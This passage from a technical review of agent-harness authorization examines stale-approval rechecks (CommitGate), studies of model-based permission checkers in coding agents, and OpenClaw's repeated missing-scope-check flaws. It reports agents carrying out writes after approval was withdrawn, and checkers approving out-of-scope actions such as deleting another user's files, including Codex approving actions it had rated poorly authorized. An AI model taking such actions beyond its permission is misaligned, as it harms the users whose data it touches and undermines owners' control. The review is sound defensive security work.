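Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a program that selects a complete justification for the service to verify. In a test with LangChain's approval step, the conditions for approval changed after the model had requested a write. LangChain carried out all 28 such writes because its approval step doesn't recheck the facts before running the tool. The version with CommitGate refused all 28. A separate program, written without CommitGate, used the owners' logs to determine which writes were authorized.

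Telling the model about a change helped, but not enough to replace the check. In simulated office tasks where an owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks with an unauthorized effect when it was not told of the change, and none when it was. For the open model Gemma 4, telling it reduced the number only from 34 to 10. Someone may also withdraw approval after the model has last looked.

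CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program making the same checks. The bigger drawback is that strict approvals easily become invalid. In some tests, an edit to an unrelated field invalidated an approval because the policy tied the approval to the whole ticket. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change invalidated the other 15 approvals.

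When one service holds the approval and another holds the record, CommitGate uses a short-lived, single-use reservation. The reservation can stay valid after someone withdraws the approval, so the owner has to choose an expiry time that limits this risk without interrupting too much legitimate work.

To investigate an approval later, a reviewer needs a record of it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend logging the identity of each approval, who is responsible for it and how many times the harness has used it. In earlier research they cite, agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

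### Permission checkers that use a model

Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each have an automatic mode in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to confirm each one. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., November 2026) tested these checkers on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

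In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved the proposal.

As in this example, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. The researchers then stated the permitted environment, owner and software component in each request and submitted the same actions again.

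| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier percentages because the researchers repeated the original decisions to get a baseline. The paper's abstract reports the fall from 67–92% to 8–26% for the 132 actions, but the rates in its table cover all 143.

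Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked many more authorized actions.

Giving the checker more information about the targets reduced misses overall only once the rules were explicit. In a common test procedure, the researchers added tool outputs and the targets' current attributes to the original requests. The miss rate barely changed, from 58% to 59%, although the share of authorized actions blocked fell from 25% to 16%. With the scope stated, tool outputs alone reduced misses from 9% to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so the checker needs an earlier output to identify the job's owner.

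Codex sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. In one run with explicit rules, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as low in authorization and medium in risk, then approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. Low risk is reasonable to consider, but it doesn't give an agent permission to delete a colleague's files.

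The added rules came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct, which a user's instructions often won't be. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately ambiguous. Still, conditions about an object's owner or environment are simple comparisons. Once someone has stated them, a policy engine could apply them without a model if the harness first looks up the object's attributes.

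### Central policy compared with checks in handlers

The strongest argument for central policy is uniformity. OpenClaw's maintainers added the administrator check to `/config`, `/acp` and `/allowlist` in separate releases, after separate reports. If one rule had covered every command that changes settings, one fix would probably have corrected all three. A reviewer could also read the rule without searching through handlers, and a solver could show whether an edit gave anyone new permissions.

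That would have helped only if the engine received accurate information. In the OpenClaw plugin flaw described earlier, an internal client with administrator scopes replaced the real caller, so a central rule that required an administrator would also have allowed the request.

An engine may also lack context that a handler has. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is stateless by design, so it keeps no history of what an agent has done. A rule that permits refunds below $500 would permit ten refunds of $499 in a row. The harness could send a running total with each request, but it would have to keep that total accurate when several requests arrive at once.

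Rules can go out of date as the harness changes. If the policy denies by default, a new action with no rule won't work, and someone will probably notice. A new setting within an action that the policy already permits is more dangerous, because everything still works. OpenClaw's hand-written list of protected settings failed this way. Moving such a list into a policy file makes it easier to review but doesn't keep it complete.

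A fault in a central engine also affects more than a fault in one handler, which affects only one command. A fault like the one in ScopeGate's prototype affects every payment that passes through the engine. To avoid such faults in Cedar, Disselkoen and colleagues proved properties such as "forbid overrides permit" for a model of about 1,700 lines, and compared the model with the production code on millions of random inputs. They found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 through testing. The proofs don't directly cover the production code, which has nearly 16,000 lines. If the engine goes down, a harness that fails closed stops working, and one that fails open loses its protection.

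Strict enforcement can also make an agent less useful. Millstone and colleagues compared agents with and without their control in 3,621 trials. With the control, protected data reached the agent or a forbidden action took place in 0.2% of trials, down from 57.6%. The agent did what the user asked in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%. The policy prohibited some of the lost work, and the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points in a weighted comparison. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses a version of the control in production, and they ran the trials against simulated services.

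For a harness like OpenClaw, a central policy seems the better place to decide which callers may perform which actions, because those decisions have to be consistent across commands. The harness should request each decision in its dispatching code, because if every handler has to call the policy engine itself, developers can leave out that call as easily as they left out the old check. Internal calls should go through the same check, with the original caller's identity attached.

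Other checks belong close to the action they guard, including whether a record has changed and whether the command about to run is the approved one. Millstone and colleagues' arrangement of two policies suggests how to combine these with central checks. The central policy would set the most that a caller may do, and a handler could only restrict the caller further.

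## Repairing the whole family of handlers and testing the repair

When a harness keeps its permission checks in the handlers, fixing one handler does not fix the others. OpenClaw's advisories from early 2026 show this repeatedly. In each case below, a caller with only `operator.write` could do something that OpenClaw reserved for another scope.

| Where the scope check was missing | Advisory published | Release with the fix |
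|---|---|---|
| `/approve` | 17 February | 2026.2.2 |
| `/config` | 9 March | 2026.3.7 |
| Session reset through `agent` | 13 March | 2026.3.11 |
| `/acp` | 26 March | 2026.3.22 |
| Session reset through `agent`, again | 26 March | 2026.3.23 |
| `/allowlist` | 30 March | 2026.3.24 |
| `/verbose` | 31 March | 2026.3.28 |
| Session reset through `chat.send` | 1 April | 2026.3.28 |
| Talk Voice settings | 7 April | 2026.3.28 |
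| Telegram settings and scheduled jobs | 7 April | 2026.3.28 |

The publication dates are those in GitLab and OSV, except the one for `/config`, which comes from Vibe Security Radar's *GHSA-hfpr-jhpq-x4rm* (2026).

An advisory can appear well after the fix. According to OSV's *GHSA-3q42-xmxv-9vfr* (2026), the Talk Voice fix dates from 25 March, 13 days before the advisory. Release versions are therefore a better guide than advisory dates to which flaws were still open. Release 2026.3.22 fixed `/acp` but left `/allowlist` open. Release 2026.3.24 fixed `/allowlist` but still contained the last four flaws in the table. One of these, described in GitLab's *GHSA-5h2w-qmfp-ggp6* (2026), let a caller use `/verbose` to save a session setting that only administrators could change directly.

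Session resets needed three repairs because the first introduced a shared service but left the administrator check on `sessions.reset`. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30548* (2026) traces the second flaw to the `agent` handler, which could reach the reset function without that check. According to Endor Labs' *GHSA-5r8f-96gm-5j6g*, a caller could use the third route, `chat.send`, to archive a session's transcript and force a new session to start.

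A check inside the shared function would probably have covered all three routes. The maintainers would then have had to decide straight away whether people could reset their own conversations.

### What the `/allowlist` report recommended

The `/allowlist` report on GitLab makes four recommendations:

1. Add the `operator.admin` check to every part of the command that makes changes.
2. Test that OpenClaw refuses a caller with `operator.write` and accepts one with `operator.admin`.
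3. Cover both places where the command saves changes, the configuration file and the pairing store.
4. Search the other chat commands that make changes for the same omission.

Adding the check took little work because OpenClaw already had a function for it. The other report of this flaw, GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9, recommends putting the check before the handler applies an edit or writes the file. It also warns that the owner's setting for configuration changes from chat does not replace checking the caller's scope.

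The tests need both scopes because a handler that refuses everyone would pass a test for refusal, and one with no check would pass a test for acceptance. They also need to cover both the configuration file and the pairing store, since the handler updates them separately.

In the earlier example of two sibling handlers, one test could cover every command that changes settings:

```
for command in commands_that_change_settings():
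    for place in command.saves_to:
        before = read(place)
        assert run(command, scope="write") == "refused"
        assert read(place) == before
        assert run(command, scope="admin") == "accepted"
        assert read(place) != before
```

The comparisons with `before` confirm that a refused command changed nothing and that an accepted one saved its change. The list of commands should come from the code that registers them, so the test includes new commands automatically. OpenClaw's tests for the `/acp` repair cover both scopes but only that command, so they could not have exposed the flaw in `/allowlist`.

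### Whether anyone did the wider audit

Neither `/allowlist` advisory links to a fix commit, so they don't show whether the maintainers added tests for both storage places or searched the other commands. The Talk Voice and Telegram fixes in the later advisories both date from 25 March, the day after the reporter confirmed the `/allowlist` flaw in a released version, which suggests that someone was examining related code that week.

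However, both advisories credit the same outside reporter, and each of the last four flaws in the table has its own fix commit. This looks more like a series of individual reports than a planned audit, although the maintainers may have searched the code without announcing it.

The recommendation to search chat commands may also have been too narrow. The Telegram advisory names `send`, not `chat.send`, as the route to the flaw. Tracing every caller of the code that saves settings would be more likely to find such a route. Static analysis can suggest candidates, but most of the ClawAudit findings that its developers checked in current OpenClaw code were false alarms.

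### When an existing test protects the flaw

A test can make a flaw harder to remove if it checks for the flawed behavior. OpenClaw's tests for Telegram groups included one titled, in part, "allows group messages from senders in allowFrom (by username)". It passed only if OpenClaw processed a message from someone whose username was on the owner's list. A developer who removed username matching would have seen the test fail and might have restored it.

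Suwansathit and colleagues describe how the repair reversed this test. The maintainers retitled it to say that OpenClaw blocks these messages, and changed the expected number of calls to the processing code from one to zero. The test will now fail if someone restores username matching. When a security repair breaks an older test, the reviewer should ask whether the test describes behaviour the project still wants.

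### Using types to find leftover code

The Nextcloud Talk adapter also had tests confirming that it matched people by display name, without asking whether that was safe. Its repair relied on TypeScript, which checks how a program uses its data before the program runs. The function that compares a sender with the owner's list also returns the reason for a match. The maintainers removed one of the permitted reasons:

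```
before:  "wildcard" | "id" | "name"
after:   "wildcard" | "id"
```

A "wildcard" match means the list admits everyone. If other code still checks for a match by "name", the compiler reports an error because the function can no longer return that value. The maintainers also removed the sender's name from the function's inputs and updated the three places that supplied it.

The type protects only code that uses this function. It could not prevent another adapter from comparing names, and Slack's list could still depend on display names until release 2026.5.3. The type also would not reveal a missing scope check, because it describes how a sender matched a list, not what the sender may do.

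Suwansathit and colleagues propose a broader use of types, in which requests between parts of a harness carry validated information about their origin. A single policy boundary could then check whether that origin permits the requested command and its arguments. They don't report building or testing this design.

### Sparing owners with old settings

If the maintainers had only removed username matching from the Telegram adapter, people on owners' existing lists would have lost access without explanation. The repair tool mentioned earlier prevents this by replacing usernames with numeric IDs. Owners run this migration with the maintenance command `openclaw doctor --fix`.

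The migration can only find a username's current holder. If a friend has given up a username and a stranger has claimed it, the migration could put the stranger's permanent ID on the list. An owner should confirm the converted IDs with the people concerned, especially if the list is old.

### Local patches, shared checks and default deny

Default-deny registration means that the harness refuses any action for which developers haven't specified a required permission.

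| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs | Evidence from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patch | The reported flaw | Every sibling needs its own repair | Ten scope repairs across seven releases |
| Shared check function | Different versions of the same check | One mistake can affect every caller | One routing flaw affected several groups of commands |
| Default-deny registration | Access to unclassified methods | Developers must classify each method before it works | OpenClaw uses it, but has published no measurement of its effect |

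A local patch is still a sensible first step because it can reach users quickly, but it is a mistake to stop there. The `/allowlist` fix was available within six days of the reporter confirming the flaw.

A shared function helps only if handlers call it and it receives accurate information. OpenClaw had a suitable function for checking scopes, but `/allowlist` didn't call it. In the inherited-routes flaw, for which GitLab published an advisory in July, OpenClaw mistook a Gateway client's command for one from an outside chat service. According to Miggo's copy of the advisory, the affected commands cover approvals, plugins, configuration, MCP, allowlists and ACP.

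The function's name, `requireGatewayClientScopeForInternalChannel`, fits that explanation because it suggests that the check applies only to commands from an internal channel. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for `/allowlist` alone. Sharing the check also lets one correction reach every command at once, and GitLab lists a single fixed release, 2026.5.18.

Suwansathit and colleagues have not tested the shared identity function they propose for adapters, so the case for it is still only an argument.

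OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes a default-deny rule for Gateway methods. If a developer forgets to classify a new method, the Gateway blocks calls to it. But the rule can't prevent every missing check, because `chat.send` is classified suitably for ordinary messages but also carries commands that need more privilege. To catch the `/allowlist` omission, the project would also have had to assign a required scope to each chat command.

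OpenClaw applied default deny to settings in May. According to OSV, the repair rejects any configuration change the model proposes unless it is on a permitted list, whereas the old guard blocked only changes to settings on a protected list. The drawback is that an agent can't change a harmless new setting until a developer permits it.

Nobody appears to have measured whether default deny reduces missing checks in OpenClaw. Comparing advisories from before and after its introduction would be difficult, because the number of people looking for flaws also changed. The main argument for default deny is that a forgotten classification causes a refusal rather than unauthorized access.

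For a family of chat commands, it is probably best to patch the exposed handler first, then move the authorization check into code that every handler must use. Denying access by default can cover commands that developers add later.

### Flaw or design choice

Before repairing sibling handlers, a project must decide whether the difference between them is a mistake. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* bases this decision on documented trust boundaries. It requires reporters to identify the faulty code, reproduce the problem in a current version and explain why the policy's exclusions don't apply.

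| Reported behaviour | How OpenClaw classifies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A caller with `operator.write` changes the allowlist | Flaw | The change requires `operator.admin` |
| A holder of the shared secret gets full access over certain HTTP routes | Design choice | Those routes have no narrower scopes |
| A plugin the owner installed runs commands on the host | Design choice | Installing a plugin gives it that trust |
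| Only one of two routes detects a disguised command | Possible improvement | The detection is not a security boundary |

The last row matters when comparing sibling handlers because OpenClaw doesn't accept every inconsistency as a vulnerability. The `/allowlist` reporter used similar commands to locate the boundary, then showed that `/allowlist` crossed it and that the flaw didn't depend on hostile operators sharing a Gateway or on the HTTP routes with full access.

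A sceptical maintainer could still have objected that the policy treats every authenticated Gateway caller as a trusted operator. The maintainers' assessment of the Talk Voice flaw suggests a compromise. They called it a "real shipped" bug but rated it medium severity because the access was narrow. A scope violation by a trusted operator can therefore still be a flaw, though a less serious one than access by a stranger.

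Documentation and tests don't always settle the question. Twilio's exception to signature verification was a documented option, and Telegram's username matching had a passing test, yet the maintainers later removed both. OpenClaw also lists updating voice settings among the actions that `operator.write` permits, although the Talk Voice advisory allows only administrators to save its configuration. These rules may be compatible if some voice settings are temporary, but a reviewer would have to ask the maintainers.

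The policy has also changed. Another version lacks the clauses on HTTP routes and differences in detection, so a reviewer should record which version a decision relied on.

OpenClaw's rule on duplicate reports may encourage narrow repairs. The reporter of the `/allowlist` flaw had to distinguish it from the earlier one in `/acp`, and described it as the same class of flaw in a different command. That description was correct, but maintainers who treat each command as a separate case can overlook the wider family of handlers.

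A written policy can still reduce the number of poor reports. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an automated review of curl, a data transfer program, that set aside some findings because the project's policy excluded them. The review produced less noise than comparable reviews of projects without a policy. This observation comes from only a few reviews, and a policy that excludes too much could lead an automated reviewer to discard real flaws.

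### Evidence that the repair is complete

Before closing the work, a reviewer should ask for:

- a list of every route to the same lasting change, with the scope each route now requires and the reason for any exception
- the fix commits, with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code
- test results for both scopes at every place where the handlers save data
- tests through each supported route, including routes that a session can inherit
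- an explanation for every older test whose expected result changed
- a list of settings that a migration changed, for the owner to confirm

The reviewer should also check that the published package contains the repair. According to OSV's copy of the advisory, the maintainers confirmed that the `/acp` fix was in release 2026.3.22 and in two later releases. If the developer can't supply the list of routes, the reviewer can approve the repair of the reported handler but should leave the review of the related handlers open.
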